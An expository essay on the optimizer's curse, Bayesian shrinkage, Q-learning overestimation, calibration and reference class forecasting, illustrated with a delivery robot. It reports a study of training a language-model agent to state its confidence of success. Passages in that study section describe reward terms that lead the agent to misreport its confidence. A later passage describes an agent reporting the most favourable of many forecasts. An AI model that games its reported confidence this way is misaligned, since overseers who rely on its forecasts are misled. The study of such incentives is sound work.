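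Smith and Winkler illustrate the effect with three options that are all worth zero. The estimates of their value have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so a decision-maker who takes it at face value overestimates the chosen option by 0.85 on average. The blog post *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* quotes a textbook calculation for 30 such options, where the average overestimate is about two standard deviations.

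The effect is weaker when the options really differ, because the option that looks best is then more likely to be the best. But it weakens more slowly than Smith and Winkler first reported. *Correction to: "The Optimizer's Curse"* (2007) replaces some of their figures because of an error in their simulation. If the true values of the three options lie one standard deviation apart, the expected disappointment is 0.54 standard deviations, where the original paper had 0.22. If they lie two standard deviations apart, it is 0.21 instead of 0.05, even though the agent picks the right option 92% of the time. The original figure of 0.85 for equal options was correct.

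### Ten plans and a simulator

Suppose the delivery robot compares ten plans, each with a true success rate of one half. The robot has a correct world model and simulates each plan 20 times. The share of successes for any one plan has a standard error of about 0.11, and the highest of the ten shares averages 0.67. With 100 equally good plans, the highest share would average 0.77. Comparing more plans therefore raises the predicted chance of success for the chosen plan, while its real chance stays at one half.

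The robot could run more simulations of every plan. With 500 runs each, the best of ten would average about 0.53. A remedy that takes less computation is to choose a plan using the first 20 runs, set those runs aside and simulate the chosen plan again. The new runs did not affect the choice, so they average 0.5.

Fresh runs correct for luck in the first runs, but they repeat any error in the model. Suppose that under the model the plans' success rates vary around 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.1. The winner's share of successes averages about 0.73 in its first 20 runs and about 0.60 in fresh runs. If the model is right, 0.60 is the real rate, and the robot has found a better plan than most. If the real rates are all 0.5 and the variation comes entirely from mistakes in the model, the truck will arrive half the time, but fresh runs will still give 0.60, so the robot can't distinguish these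 cases by simulating.

In the second case, running more simulations before choosing does harm. With unlimited runs, the robot would reliably pick the plan that the model overrates most, and its forecast would average 0.65.

*Decision System Engineering* (Arbuzov, 2026) models panels of human evaluators whose errors are partly chance and partly lasting bias. Averaging twelve evaluators cuts the chance part to 0.29 of one person's. But if their biases have a correlation of 0.9, averaging all twelve reduces bias only about as much as averaging 1.1 independent evaluators would. Averaging twelve world models trained on the same recordings would probably give a robot much the same result.

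Arbuzov also considers a bidder with a perfect estimate who competes against nine bidders with noisy estimates for an item worth the same to all. The perfect estimate is the highest only if all nine others are too low, which happens about once in 500 contests. Likewise, if an agent compares ten equally good plans and knows the value of one exactly but has noisy estimates for the rest, the plan it knows exactly will rank first only about once in 500 times. Choosing the plan with the highest estimate therefore favours plans the agent knows little about.

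An error that shifts every plan's estimate by the same amount does not affect which plan is chosen, so it adds nothing to the optimizer's curse, but it stays in the forecast. A robot whose model is too pessimistic about the whole town could still underestimate its chances after picking the best-looking plan.

### Shrinking the estimate

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to treat an estimate as evidence about a plan's value, and to combine it with what the agent believed before the analysis. Suppose that among plans of this kind the true values follow a normal distribution with mean m and variance τ², which serves as the *prior*. The estimate V is normally distributed around the true value μ with variance σ². Bayes' rule multiplies the two bell curves, and the logarithm of their product, apart from a constant, is

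−(μ − m)² / 2τ² − (V − μ)² / 2σ²

This is a bell curve again. Its centre lies where the slope is zero, at (μ − m)/τ² = (V − μ)/σ². Solving for μ gives the corrected estimate:

corrected estimate = m + w(V − m), where w = τ² / (τ² + σ²)

The weight w is the prior variance divided by the total variance, which is the share of the spread in estimates that comes from real differences among plans. If all plans are equally good, w is 0 and the agent should ignore its estimates. If the estimates are exact, w is 1 and they need no correction.

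Suppose the robot knows that real success rates average 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.1, so the prior variance is 0.01. Estimating a plan's success rate from 20 runs adds a sampling variance of about 0.012, so w is 0.01/0.022, or 0.45. A plan that succeeded in 15 of 20 runs has a raw estimate of 0.75 and a corrected estimate of 0.61. If it had succeeded in 150 of 200 runs, w would be 0.89 and the corrected estimate would be 0.72. Success rates can't follow a normal curve exactly because they lie between 0 and 1, but the usual prior for proportions also gives 0.61 for the 20-run case.

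If the robot has simulated every plan equally often, the correction changes the forecast but not the ranking of the plans. Gelman (2026), in *The optimizer's curse*, stresses that the curse is an overoptimistic valuation and does not imply a bad decision. If the robot has tested some plans more than others, the correction can also change which plan it chooses. For example, a plan that succeeded in 16 of 20 runs (0.80) looks better than one that succeeded in 140 of 200 (0.70), but the corrected estimates are 0.64 and 0.68.

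The correction can also raise an estimate. If the robot has only three plans and the best of them succeeded in 8 of 20 runs, that plan's estimated chance of success rises from 0.40 to 0.45, because poor results, like good ones, are partly due to luck.

The correction depends on the prior, and readers who commented on *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* asked where the prior should come from. An agent that fits it to the spread of its own simulated results treats the model's mistakes as real differences between plans. In the case where all ten plans really succeed half the time, the correct weight is zero, but the fitted weight would be 0.45. A prior with the wrong mean also distorts the forecasts. If the robot's prior mean is 0.7 and the real average is 0.5, the error raises every forecast by 1 − w times 0.2, or 0.11 in this example. The obvious alternative is to base the prior on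 past results of similar undertakings.

### A maximum at every step

Many planners choose at every decision point they might reach, rather than just once. Gelman describes a decision tree in which chance determines the situation and the decision-maker then picks between two options with estimated payoffs. Taking the higher estimate in each situation and averaging the results overvalues the tree, because the higher estimate tends to be too high and averaging doesn't remove that bias. If the two options are equally good and their estimates have independent normal errors, each choice overstates the payoff by an average of 0.56 standard deviations. In 2007, Gelman, Rogard and Lu proposed correcting this bias with either a hierarchical Bayesian model, which shrinks the estimates as described above, or the bootstrap, which simulates the whole procedure to measure its bias.

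Agents that learn by trial and error can make the problem much worse, because they feed each overestimate into the next. In Q-learning, each update draws on the highest estimated value in the next state, discounted by γ. Thrun and Schwartz (1993), in *Issues in Using Function Approximation for Reinforcement Learning*, analysed what happens when a neural network supplies the estimates and introduces errors that average zero. If n actions are equally good and the errors are spread evenly between −ε and ε, a single update overestimates by

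γ × ε × (n − 1) / (n + 1)

on average. With five actions, ε = 1 and γ = 0.95, that comes to 0.63. If the same thing happens at every later step, the state before inherits 0.95 of the accumulated error and adds 0.63 of its own. The total approaches 0.63/(1 − 0.95), or nearly 13, although no single estimate was off by more than 1 to begin with.

This is the worst case, since it requires equally good actions everywhere. Thrun and Schwartz expected navigation to come close to it, because many moves lead to places that are about equally good. They expected less trouble in games, where few moves are good. In their simulated navigation task, reaching the goal earned a reward of 1, yet one type of network often learned values that were too high by 10 or more. The most successful method they tried failed completely once γ reached 0.98.

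*Double Q-learning* (van Hasselt, 2010) gives a plainer demonstration with roulette. The agent can place any of 170 one-dollar bets or walk away, which earns nothing. Every bet loses money on average, nearly always about five cents. After 100,000 rounds of updates, ordinary Q-learning with a standard learning rate valued every bet at more than $22. With a learning rate better suited to the algorithm, the figure was still a little under $10.

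Van Hasselt's remedy is the *double estimator*. The agent divides its data into two sets, then uses one to pick the best option and the other to estimate that option's value. Like simulating the winner afresh, this gives an unbiased estimate for the option picked. But if the agent can pick the wrong option, the estimate will on average be lower than the value of the best one. In *Double Q-learning*, the agent keeps two tables of values. At each step it picks one table at random to update, finds the best next action according to that table, and takes the action's value from the other. On the roulette problem, this approached the true values far sooner than Q-learning did, without serious underestimation.

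In a second experiment, set in a small grid world with very noisy rewards, the double method found much better policies than ordinary Q-learning. But its estimate of the return from the starting state was not much closer to the truth after 10,000 steps, which shows that a method can improve an agent's choices while its predictions stay poor.

Most deep-learning versions of the idea apply it only in part. The standard one, Double DQN, trains a single network and uses an older copy of it as the second estimator, so their errors remain correlated. Nagarajan, White and Machado (2025), in *Double Q-learning for Value-based Deep Reinforcement Learning, Revisited*, trained two value functions that evaluate each other's choices. Across 57 Atari games, their method overestimated less than Double DQN and played better in aggregate. Agents that learn whole distributions of returns can overestimate in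 the same way, at least when they update towards the distribution of the next action with the highest average. A chance of success read from such a distribution can be too high for this reason alone.

### Which gap matters

The double estimator is right about the option it picks and too low about the best option available. Whether that counts as a fault depends on what the estimate is for. Berman, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Valuing Winners*, distinguish three quantities in the setting of business experiments, where a firm tries several treatments and adopts the one with the best result. The *selective* bias is the winner's estimate minus the winner's own true value. The *global* bias is the winner's estimate minus the value of the truly best treatment. *Regret* is what the firm loses by failing to adopt the best one. The three are linked:

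selective bias − global bias = regret

Smith and Winkler's three options show how far apart these can be. The table gives averages, in standard deviations of the estimation error.

| Gap between neighbouring options | Chance of choosing the best | Selective bias | Global bias | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0 |
| 0.4 | 0.50 | 0.78 | 0.51 | 0.27 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.54 | 0.22 | 0.32 |
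| 2 | 0.92 | 0.21 | 0.05 | 0.16 |

The selective bias column gives the corrected figures for disappointment. The figures that Smith and Winkler withdrew match the global bias column to within about a hundredth. Anyone who compared the winner's estimate with the best available value, as global bias does, would have concluded that the problem nearly disappears at a gap of 2, even though decision-makers would still have been disappointed.

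A dispatcher deciding whether to send the truck needs the selective bias to be small, because the truck will follow the plan the robot chose. An engineer who wants to know how well any plan could do in this town cares about the global bias. While the robot is still choosing a plan, it should minimise regret.

Berman and colleagues compared corrections for these aims in simulated experiments and found that none was best in every case. They recommend *cross-fitting* for predicting the winner's own value when the treatments are equal or differ little. This method chooses a treatment using one part of the data, evaluates it on the rest, then swaps the parts and averages the results. They prefer the bootstrap for the global bias when differences are small or moderate. The raw estimate did best for both aims when the differences were large. They also recommend raw estimates for regret, since setting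 data aside makes it harder to identify the best treatment. Corrections tend to make estimates more variable, so a manager who tests a new design against a well-tuned existing one may no longer be able to tell, after correction, whether the new design is better.

A robot loses little by setting aside simulated runs, but setting aside real trips, which are scarce, is a serious loss. Iyengar, Lam and Wang (2023), in *Optimizer's Information Criterion*, derive a formula that estimates the optimistic bias and subtracts it, so that all the data can go into the decision. They tested it on a portfolio of 40 assets with 100 observations. The raw estimates were too favourable, while five-fold cross-validation was too unfavourable because it makes each trial decision with only 80% of the data. The formula was accurate enough to identify the best setting for the optimizer. It requires mathematical knowledge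 of the cost function and of how the data determine the decision, which designers of a planner built on a large neural network may not have.

### Does a Bayesian need a further correction?

A reader of *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* objected that shrinking all the estimates merely produces a new batch with the same problem. An agent that then takes the plan with the highest corrected estimate has again chosen a maximum, so one might expect the curse to return.

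The objection fails if the prior is right. Smith and Winkler explain that the original estimates are unbiased for given true values, but when the agent decides, it knows the estimates and not the true values. Those estimates determine its choice, so the expected value of the chosen plan, given the estimates, is that plan's corrected estimate. In the earlier example with a correct model, the chosen plan's raw estimate averages 0.73, its corrected estimate averages 0.60, and the plan succeeds 60% of the time.

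*Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (Mudd, Friedberg and colleagues at Meta, 2025) argues that whether a Bayesian must adjust further for selection depends on how the experiments were selected. If a company tests many different product changes, launches those that do well, and estimates the effect of each, no further adjustment is needed, because each change has its own true effect drawn from the prior. An adjustment is necessary if the company tests a single change repeatedly and estimates its effect only from the tests that passed. A robot that compares ten plans is in the first situation. It is in the second if it simulates one plan in batches until a batch looks good enough, then forecasts from that batch alone. It could avoid the problem by including the failed batches in its forecast.

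Mudd and colleagues also tested what happens when the prior is wrong. In simulations, ordinary shrinkage did best with a correct prior but lost accuracy when the prior had the wrong mean or when extreme effects were more common than it allowed. Their own method, which lets the strength of the shrinkage vary between experiments, lost less accuracy in these cases. On 167 real experiments that had each been run twice, ordinary shrinkage reduced the average error by 12% compared with the raw estimates, and their method reduced it by 21%. So an imperfect prior can still improve accuracy on average, but this is a weaker result than removing bias, which shrinkage is proven to do only when the prior is correct.

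### Calibrated by one's own lights

The most general form of the claim that a Bayesian needs no correction rests on Dawid's theorem. Under this theorem, a coherent forecaster, one whose probabilities are consistent with one another, must be certain of being well calibrated in the long run. A tester may select each event for the test set using anything known before its outcome, including the forecast itself. If the test set keeps growing, the forecaster must believe with probability 1 that the difference between the average forecast in the set and the share of events that occur will shrink to zero. This is because, by the forecaster's own probabilities, each error averages zero whatever came before it, so the errors cancel out in the long run.

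The test set can be limited to attempts where the agent picked a plan because its forecast was high, since the agent picks before it sees the result. A coherent agent therefore doesn't expect the plans it chooses to do worse than it forecast.

But the probability of 1 is the agent's own judgment. Joseph Kadane, in a comment published with Dawid's paper, gives the example of someone who is sure that it will rain on every odd-numbered day and on no even-numbered one. This person is perfectly coherent, expects to be perfectly calibrated, and will probably be proved wrong within days. Dawid shows that the expectation does come true if the prior covers a family of possible processes that includes the real one and the data are enough to identify it, because the forecasts then approach the true probabilities. A robot whose prior allows for two gang habits has this assurance only if the gang has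 one of them.

No prior, however broad, is calibrated in every world. Dawid doubted that such a prior could exist, and *Self-Calibrating Priors Do Not Exist* (Oakes, 1985) proved that it can't. For any prior, Oakes constructs a world in which the real chance of rain depends on the forecast and always differs from it. The truck would be in such a world if the gang could learn its forecasts and set an ambush only when the forecast was 0.5 or higher. The truck would then fail whenever it was confident, and its forecasts below 0.5 would all be too low.

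Researchers disagree about how seriously to take such cases. Belot (2013), in *Failure of Calibration Is Typical*, proves that every forecasting system is miscalibrated on topologically typical sequences of outcomes. Belot asks whether it can be rational to be certain of success at a task where failure is typical. Cisewski, Kadane and colleagues, in *Standards for Modest Bayesian Credences*, reply to another of Belot's papers that uses the same notion of typicality. They point out that, by this standard, a sequence of coin tosses in which the share of heads settles at one half is atypical. In a typical sequence, the share never settles and keeps swinging between values close to 0 and close to 1. Using this standard as a guide to belief would require an immodest certainty that such swings will occur.

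The reply is convincing about topological typicality, which is a poor measure of what a robot is likely to meet on the road. But Oakes's result does not depend on that measure, and neither does the everyday possibility that a prior omits what the gang is really doing.

Dawid shows that a coherent forecaster can't correct its forecasts to match a bad record. If events that it forecasts at 30% happen only 20% of the time, it can't start saying 20% instead, because each forecast of 30% already took the whole record into account. Dawid nevertheless concludes that forecasters should hold their probabilities provisionally and revise or replace them when the record clearly contradicts them, while admitting that this is incoherent and doesn't guarantee better results. Dawid adds that the dilemma would be harmless for a statistical system that people built and never regarded as infallible. A delivery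 robot is such a system, so its designers can correct its forecasts from the results of real trips without worrying about its coherence.

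## The view that past results are a better guide than the plan

Past results can serve as the prior for shrinkage. Some researchers go further and argue that a forecaster should start from those results and give much less weight to the details of the plan.

In *Intuitive Prediction*, Kahneman and Tversky (1977) distinguish *singular* information, which concerns the case at hand, from *distributional* information, which concerns how similar cases turned out. For a new novel, the author, style and plot are singular information, and the sales of other novels are distributional. A forecaster taking an *internal* approach works through the details of the plan, while one taking an *external* approach considers how long similar projects usually take, without trying to work out how this one might go wrong. Later writers call these approaches the inside view and the outside view.

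Kahneman and Tversky argue that people rely far too much on the inside view. One result, which they call the *planning fallacy*, is that people underestimate how long a project will take even when they have often missed their schedules before. Part of the reason is that small risks add up. A building is finished on time only if there is no strike, late delivery, unusual weather or other delay. If ten independent hazards each have a 5% chance of occurring, the chance that none occurs is only about 60%, but a planner who considers them one at a time will find each of them unlikely. Planners who add slack usually add too little, because they stay close to their first estimate.

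A robot that simulates its plan gets this arithmetic right for every hazard in its model, but it misses the hazards its designers left out. Past results include the effects of hazards that nobody thought to list. *Updating the Evidence Behind the Optimism Bias Uplifts for Transport Appraisals* (2020), a revision of British guidance on transport costs, similarly treats simulating a project many times as only partly an outside view, because the results still depend on the manager's assumptions.

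### Students who knew their own record

*Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"* (Buehler, Griffin and Ross, 1994) reports five studies of how students predict when work will be finished. In the first, 37 students close to completing an honours thesis predicted when they would submit it. Those who finished while the researchers were still keeping records had predicted 34 days on average and took 55.5. Only 30% of the students met the date they had called their most accurate prediction, and fewer than half met even the date they had given for the case in which everything went as poorly as it possibly could. Students who predicted longer times did tend to take longer, with a correlation of 0.77 between predicted and actual times. Their forecasts therefore ranked the theses well but were badly calibrated, like those of agent D in the first section.

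The second study asked 104 students about two projects they meant to finish within a week, one for university and one not. The university projects took 10.7 days instead of the predicted 5.8, and the others took 9.2 days instead of 5.0. On average the students were 74% certain of finishing the university project by the predicted time, and 37% did. For the other project they were 70% certain, and 43% finished on time. Students who knew that the researchers would check their accuracy were just as optimistic as the rest, so the predictions were probably sincere. *Backward planning*, a later paper on a planning technique, cites evidence of the same error in personal, academic and work tasks.

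In the third study, 78 students thought aloud while making a prediction. About 71% of their thoughts were about plans for the project, 7% about past experience and 3% about possible problems. The students could remember missing earlier predictions, but they blamed causes that were more temporary and more specific to the occasion than those they gave for a friend's lateness. Such explanations make an old failure look irrelevant to the next project.

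The fourth study tested whether a reminder would help. The researchers gave 123 students a computer exercise that took about an hour, with a deadline one or two weeks away, and the computer recorded when they finished. One group only predicted when they would finish. A second group first recalled when they had finished similar assignments. A third group also worked out when they would finish this one if they kept to their usual pattern, and described how that might happen. In the fifth study, other students predicted the finishing times of people in the first group. The table shows averages in days, rounded. Its figures for observers come from those who saw both the person's plans and the person's record.

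| Who predicted | Predicted | Actual | Average error | Average size of error | Finished by predicted time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students, no reminder | 5.5 | 6.8 | −1.3 | 1.8 | 29% |
| Students who recalled their record | 5.3 | 6.3 | −1.0 | 2.0 | 38% |
| Students who applied their record to the task | 7.0 | 7.0 | −0.1 | 1.9 | 60% |
| Observers with plans and record | 8.7 | 6.8 | +1.9 | 2.6 | 71% |

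Recalling the past had little effect by itself. Applying it to the task made the students more cautious, which removed the optimism on average but didn't help them tell which of them would be late. Individual predictions were still about two days off, with as many now too late as too early. The observers used the record much more than the students did, and were too pessimistic. One reason may be that the record was misleading. The students reported that they typically finished about one day before a deadline, but those with two weeks for this exercise took about nine days. Buehler and colleagues concede they have no compelling evidence that people can use memories of past performance to make their time estimates more accurate.

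### From a class of past cases to a forecast

Kahneman and Tversky propose a procedure in five steps, which they illustrate with a publisher who wants to forecast the sales of a book. First, the publisher chooses a *reference class*, such as other books of the same type. The second step is to find how results vary within the class, including the average, which here is 4,000 copies. Third, an expert who has read the manuscript makes an intuitive estimate of 12,000. Fourth, the publisher judges how well such estimates predict sales, as a correlation ρ. If there are no records to calculate it from, the expert can say how often they would correctly pick the better seller of two manuscripts. An answer of 80% gives 2 × 0.8 − 1 = 0.6 as a rough value for ρ. The last step shrinks the estimate towards the class average, with ρ as the weight:

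4,000 + 0.6 × (12,000 − 4,000) = 8,800

The forecaster can also use the class to estimate how uncertain the forecast should be. Under the usual assumptions of a linear relation and normal distributions, the spread for one book is the spread for the class multiplied by √(1 − ρ²), which is 0.8 when ρ is 0.6. So even a fairly good expert reduces the spread by only a fifth. If sales in the class have a standard deviation of 5,000 copies, this book's standard deviation is 4,000, and its chance of selling at least 10,000 copies is about 38%. A publisher who took the expert's forecast of 12,000 at face value would have thought the book more likely than not to sell that many.

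An expert might object that corrected forecasts almost never predict a bestseller. Kahneman and Tversky agree, but reply that a fallible forecaster can identify a few exceptional cases only by wrongly labelling many others exceptional. They also say that nobody had systematically evaluated their procedure.

*Reference class forecasting* reached public policy mainly through the planning researcher Bent Flyvbjerg. His *Procedures for Dealing with Optimism Bias in Transport Planning* (2004), written for the British transport department, gives the method in three steps. The planner finds a class of completed projects, normally at least ten, works out the distribution of their cost overruns, and decides where the new project belongs in that distribution. Flyvbjerg warns that the last step relies partly on intuition, which can reintroduce optimism.

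Suppose ten past road projects ended at −10, −3, 2, 8, 14, 16, 21, 32, 45 and 80% over budget. The midpoint is 15%, so a planner who adds 15% to a new estimate has an even chance of staying within the total. Eight of the ten overran by 32% or less, so adding 32% raises the chance to about 80%. Flyvbjerg gives the same two percentages, called uplifts, for British roads, based on a larger set of projects. For rail, the uplifts are 40% and 57%. A road estimated at £100 million would get a budget of £115 million or £132 million, depending on how much risk the funder accepts. Flyvbjerg recommends the smaller uplift only for funders who tolerate a high risk of overrun or who have many projects, so that savings on some can pay for overruns on others.

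### How well the method has worked

Reference class forecasting has mostly done well in tests, though nearly all of them come from construction and engineering. Batselier and Vanhoucke (2016), in *Practical application and empirical evaluation of reference class forecasting for project management*, compared it with simulation and with earned value management, which extrapolates from a project's progress so far, and found it the most accurate for both cost and time. Cantarelli, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *Reference class forecasting*, reviewed 61 articles and found general support for the method, with important exceptions. They report, for example, that Bayram and Al-Jibouri used it to improve cost forecasts made before the design stage for 420 public buildings in Turkey. Once detailed designs existed, statistical models based on them did better, which suggests that the inside view becomes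 more useful as the details become more reliable.

*Curbing cost overruns in infrastructure investment* (Park, 2021) compared British projects that used the method with American projects that did not. The British projects beat their target probability of finishing within budget by 12%, while the American ones fell short of theirs by 17%. The two countries differ in many other ways, so the method may not explain the whole gap. Beating the target is also a calibration error, but a finance ministry may welcome an error on the side of caution.

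The method does not always help. Cantarelli and colleagues describe a study by Fridgeirsson of 110 transport projects in Iceland, where forecasts were already fairly accurate and the method had little to correct. Jenkins, Olasehinde-Williams and Baurzhan applied it to 57 hydropower projects financed by the World Bank. It would have stopped some projects that lost money, but also some worthwhile ones, and overall it would not have improved the economic results. A uniform uplift could easily have this effect, because it raises the estimated cost of every dam by the same percentage. This corrects the average error without showing which dams will go wrong.

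Researchers also dispute why projects overrun. Flyvbjerg stresses optimism and deliberate understatement, while Love and colleagues put more weight on complexity and honest error. Predicting from past results works the same way whatever the cause, as long as the cause still operates as it did in the past.

### Recalibrating a stated probability

Most people get too little practice at forecasting to learn their own error rates. Kahneman and Tversky report that when people give a range that they are 98% sure contains some quantity, the true value typically falls outside it more than 25% of the time. Weather forecasters are an exception. Murphy and Winkler found that their ranges for the next day's temperature missed about as often as their stated confidence implied. Kahneman and Tversky attribute this to repetition and to feedback after every forecast. An AI agent that attempts thousands of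 similar tasks and has a record of each result is more like the weather forecasters than like most people.

For such an agent, the reference class can be the past occasions on which it stated about the same probability. If it succeeded on 60% of the tasks for which it had said 0.95, its next 0.95 should count as 0.6. When the agent uses many different values, there may be few results for each, and engineers often fit a smooth curve through all of them. *Platt scaling*, named after the computer scientist John Platt, uses an S-shaped curve with two adjustable numbers. Applied to a stated probability p, it first takes the log odds, L = log(p / (1 − p)), and then computes

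corrected probability = 1 / (1 + e^−(aL + b))

The engineer chooses the a and b that make the recorded results most probable. Changing b moves all the forecasts up or down, and changing a spreads them out or draws them together. For agent D in the first section, the fit gives a = 1.24 and b = −3.25, which corrects a forecast of 0.95 to 0.6 and a forecast of 0.7 to 0.1. The record limits how exact these corrections can be. The figure of 0.6 is based on 40 results, so its standard error is about eight percentage points.

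As long as a is positive, the curve always rises, so it can't improve discrimination. A strictly increasing function keeps every pair of forecasts in the same order and keeps ties tied, so AUROC, which depends only on that order, stays the same. Recalibrating agent A would only turn it into agent B, which forecast 0.3 for every task. Much the same happened to Buehler and colleagues' students when they applied their record. Their predictions were no longer too optimistic on average, but they became no more accurate.

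To improve discrimination, the correction has to use information besides the forecast. Suppose a robot predicts a 0.8 chance of success before each of 100 trips, half of them in the north of town, where 90% succeed, and half in the south, where 30% do. A single correction curve would change every forecast to 0.6. Separate corrections based on each district's past results give 0.9 in the north and 0.3 in the south, which raises the AUROC from 0.5 to 0.81.

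### Rewarding confidence against the final result

Hathidara trained the agent itself to make better reports, whereas recalibration leaves the agent unchanged and corrects its reports afterwards. The agent, a small language model called Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, worked in three text environments: household tasks in ALFWorld, adventure games in TextWorld and online shopping in WebShop. At every step it chose an action and stated its confidence, from 0 to 100, that the whole attempt would succeed. Earlier training methods had mostly based rewards on confidence in a single answer or step. Hathidara argues that only the final result provides a clear label, because a long task can have many acceptable next steps.

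When an attempt ended, every step in it received that attempt's result Y as its label, 1 for success and 0 for failure. The calibration reward for a stated confidence c, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, was one minus the squared error that the Brier score uses:

reward = 1 − (c − Y)²

Suppose the true chance of success at that point is p. With probability p the squared error is (1 − c)², and otherwise it is c². The average reward is therefore

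1 − [p(1 − c)² + (1 − p)c²] = 1 − p(1 − p) − (c − p)²

The agent's report affects only the last term, which is zero when c = p and lowers the reward otherwise. For example, an agent with a 30% chance of success loses 0.21 on average by reporting 0.3, 0.25 by reporting 0.5 and 0.30 by reporting 0. If the reward were based on the plain distance between c and Y, the same agent would lose 0.42 on average by reporting 0.3 but only 0.30 by reporting 0, so it would do best to exaggerate and report that failure is certain.

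Hathidara first trained and tested the agent on recorded attempts by its untrained version. The table shows how well confidence at each step predicted the final result. The second-to-last column gives the AUROC of a predictor that used only the step number and the length of the agent's output. The last column gives the AUROC of the trained confidence after Hathidara statistically removed the influence of both.

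| Environment | Untrained confidence | Trained confidence | Step number and length alone | Trained confidence with both removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 0.52 | 0.68 | 0.79 | 0.63 |
| TextWorld | 0.58 | 0.72 | 0.86 | 0.68 |
| WebShop | 0.46 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.81 |

Step number and length alone did better than the trained confidence in ALFWorld and TextWorld, but the trained confidence contained information beyond those two. It stayed above 0.5 after the adjustment, while the untrained confidence dropped to between 0.48 and 0.53. In the 10% of steps with the highest confidence, success was about 4.3 times as common as average in all three environments, compared with 1.1 to 1.6 times before training.

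Part of the improvement came from the agent learning to state its confidence at all. Hathidara counted a missing report as 0.5, and the untrained agent often gave none. In one WebShop test, only 8% of its outputs contained a usable number. On the steps where the untrained agent did report its confidence, its AUROC was 0.61 in ALFWorld and 0.62 in TextWorld, so the real gains there were smaller than those in the table.

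The exact form of the reward made little difference to discrimination. On WebShop, six rewards gave AUROCs between 0.82 and 0.88, and none was clearly the best statistically. One of the six was the plain distance that encourages exaggeration, which AUROC would not reveal.

### Learning the success rate

Hathidara then trained the agent on its own live attempts in ALFWorld. In each of 120 rounds, the agent tried four tasks six times each, and the training method strengthened whatever had earned more reward than the average for that task. Across four variants of the calibration reward, expected calibration error over all steps fell from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12, and the agent still completed about 20% of its tasks. A control agent rewarded only for stating its confidence in the right format still had an error of 0.43.

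Much of this improvement came from learning that success was rare. Failed attempts took more steps, so only about 5% of all steps belonged to attempts that succeeded. Training lowered average confidence from 48% to between 8% and 16%, and the Brier score from 0.25 to between 0.044 and 0.054. But the success rate per step ranged from 4.6% to 5.7% across the agents, and an agent that always gave the recorded success rate as its forecast would also have scored between 0.044 and 0.054 over all steps.

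The first three steps give a fairer test, because about 20% of them belong to successful attempts and the length of the attempt can't yet reveal the result. Always reporting the success rate would score 0.15 to 0.16 on these steps, and the trained agents scored 0.14 to 0.16. Their AUROC rose from 0.69 to between 0.74 and 0.79, while the control agent reached 0.71. Among the 10% of early steps with the highest confidence, the share that led to success rose from 49% to between 56% and 66%. The gains are real but modest, and Hathidara trained each variant only once.

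Hathidara also gave the live agents a reason to misreport by adding a small bonus to the reward, meant to keep confidence from collapsing to 0 or 1. In one variant the bonus was 0.1 × 4c(1 − c), which is highest at c = 0.5. This makes the best report (p + 0.2)/1.4 instead of p, so an agent that knows its chance is 5% should report 18%. The agent trained this way reported 16% on average. Two other variants gave a bonus for reports that differed from the task's average, and their reports averaged about 8%. Under the first bonus, the best report always rises with p, so recalibration could remove the distortion without more training.

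### Hard tasks and failing attempts

Hathidara separately measured how well the live agents could recognise hard tasks and how well they could recognise failing attempts. The test for hard tasks replaced the confidence at each step with the average for that task, so only differences between tasks could affect the score. The test for failing attempts used the comparison within a single task described in the first section, but without matching the steps.

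On the first test, the untrained ALFWorld agent already had an AUROC of 0.83 over the first three steps, and the trained agents scored between 0.85 and 0.90. Only one of the four increases was clearly larger than chance would produce. On the second test, the score was 0.61 before training and between 0.59 and 0.66 afterwards, with no reliable improvement. Few tasks had both successes and failures before and after training, so the second comparison used 7 to 13 tasks and could have missed a moderate gain.

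The clearest change came at the first step, before the environment has responded to anything, where the AUROC rose from 0.56 to between 0.64 and 0.70. With random sampling turned off, the untrained agent had reported exactly 50% confidence at this step on each of 64 tasks. Hathidara traces the change to tasks on which all six attempts ended the same way. If all six fail, the reward pushes confidence down at every step of every attempt, which teaches the agent that the task is hard but can't teach it what separates a good attempt from a bad one.

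In live training on TextWorld, the agent's ability to tell attempts apart seemed to improve at the start of a task, but not over whole attempts. The control agent did about as well over the first three steps, so the calibration reward may not have caused the improvement. On live WebShop tasks, the agent succeeded less than 2% of the time, too rarely to test this.

So the training gave the agent roughly what a reference class gives a planner, an estimate of how often tasks like this one succeed. A dispatcher could use that estimate to decide which deliveries to refuse, but it would help much less in deciding whether to call back a truck that has already left.

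### One case, many classes

The oldest objection to forecasting from a record is that every case belongs to many classes with different success rates. Suppose the truck has made 200 trips and completed 70% of them. It has completed 8 of its 20 night trips, including 2 of the 3 over the southern bridge. The forecast for tonight's trip over the bridge could be 0.70, 0.40 or 0.67. The broadest class has the most data but includes many trips unlike this one, and the narrowest has too few trips to give a reliable rate. Kahneman and Tversky describe the same trade-off for a publisher who could compare a new book with the author's other books, with books on the same topic or with all hardcover novels.

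The choice of class matters in practice. Batselier and Vanhoucke tried four classes of past projects for one construction project, from construction in general down to finishing offices. Cantarelli and colleagues report that the method beat other methods only when the past projects were similar enough to the new one. In a study of 52 projects, Servranckx, Vanhoucke and Aouam found that matching on more characteristics made forecasts more accurate but less reliable, because fewer projects remained in each class.

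Instead of choosing a single class, a forecaster can use shrinkage to combine a narrow record with a broad one. If the overall success rate of 70% counts for as much as 20 night trips, the forecast for a night trip is (8 + 14)/40, or 0.55. Lovallo, Clarke and Camerer keep the whole class but give the most similar cases more weight, and in their experiments this produced better forecasts than regression models did. Reasonable people will differ on what counts as similar and how much weight the broad record gets, so the record doesn't determine a unique forecast. It does narrow the range, since none of the truck's three records would support a forecast of 0.95.

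The freedom to choose a class can also reintroduce bias. A sponsor who wants a project approved can look for a class with a good record, and an agent that tried many classes and reported the most favourable would suffer from the optimizer's curse. A supervisor can guard against this by fixing the rule for choosing a class before anyone sees the forecasts it produces.

### Tasks without a record

Kahneman and Tversky accept that some forecasts, such as the date of a cure for leukaemia, have little or no relevant record to draw on. Likewise, nobody has built a commercial fusion power plant, and the delivery robot may be about to enter a town where no truck has been. The inside view has an advantage in these cases because an agent with a world model can at least simulate a new task.

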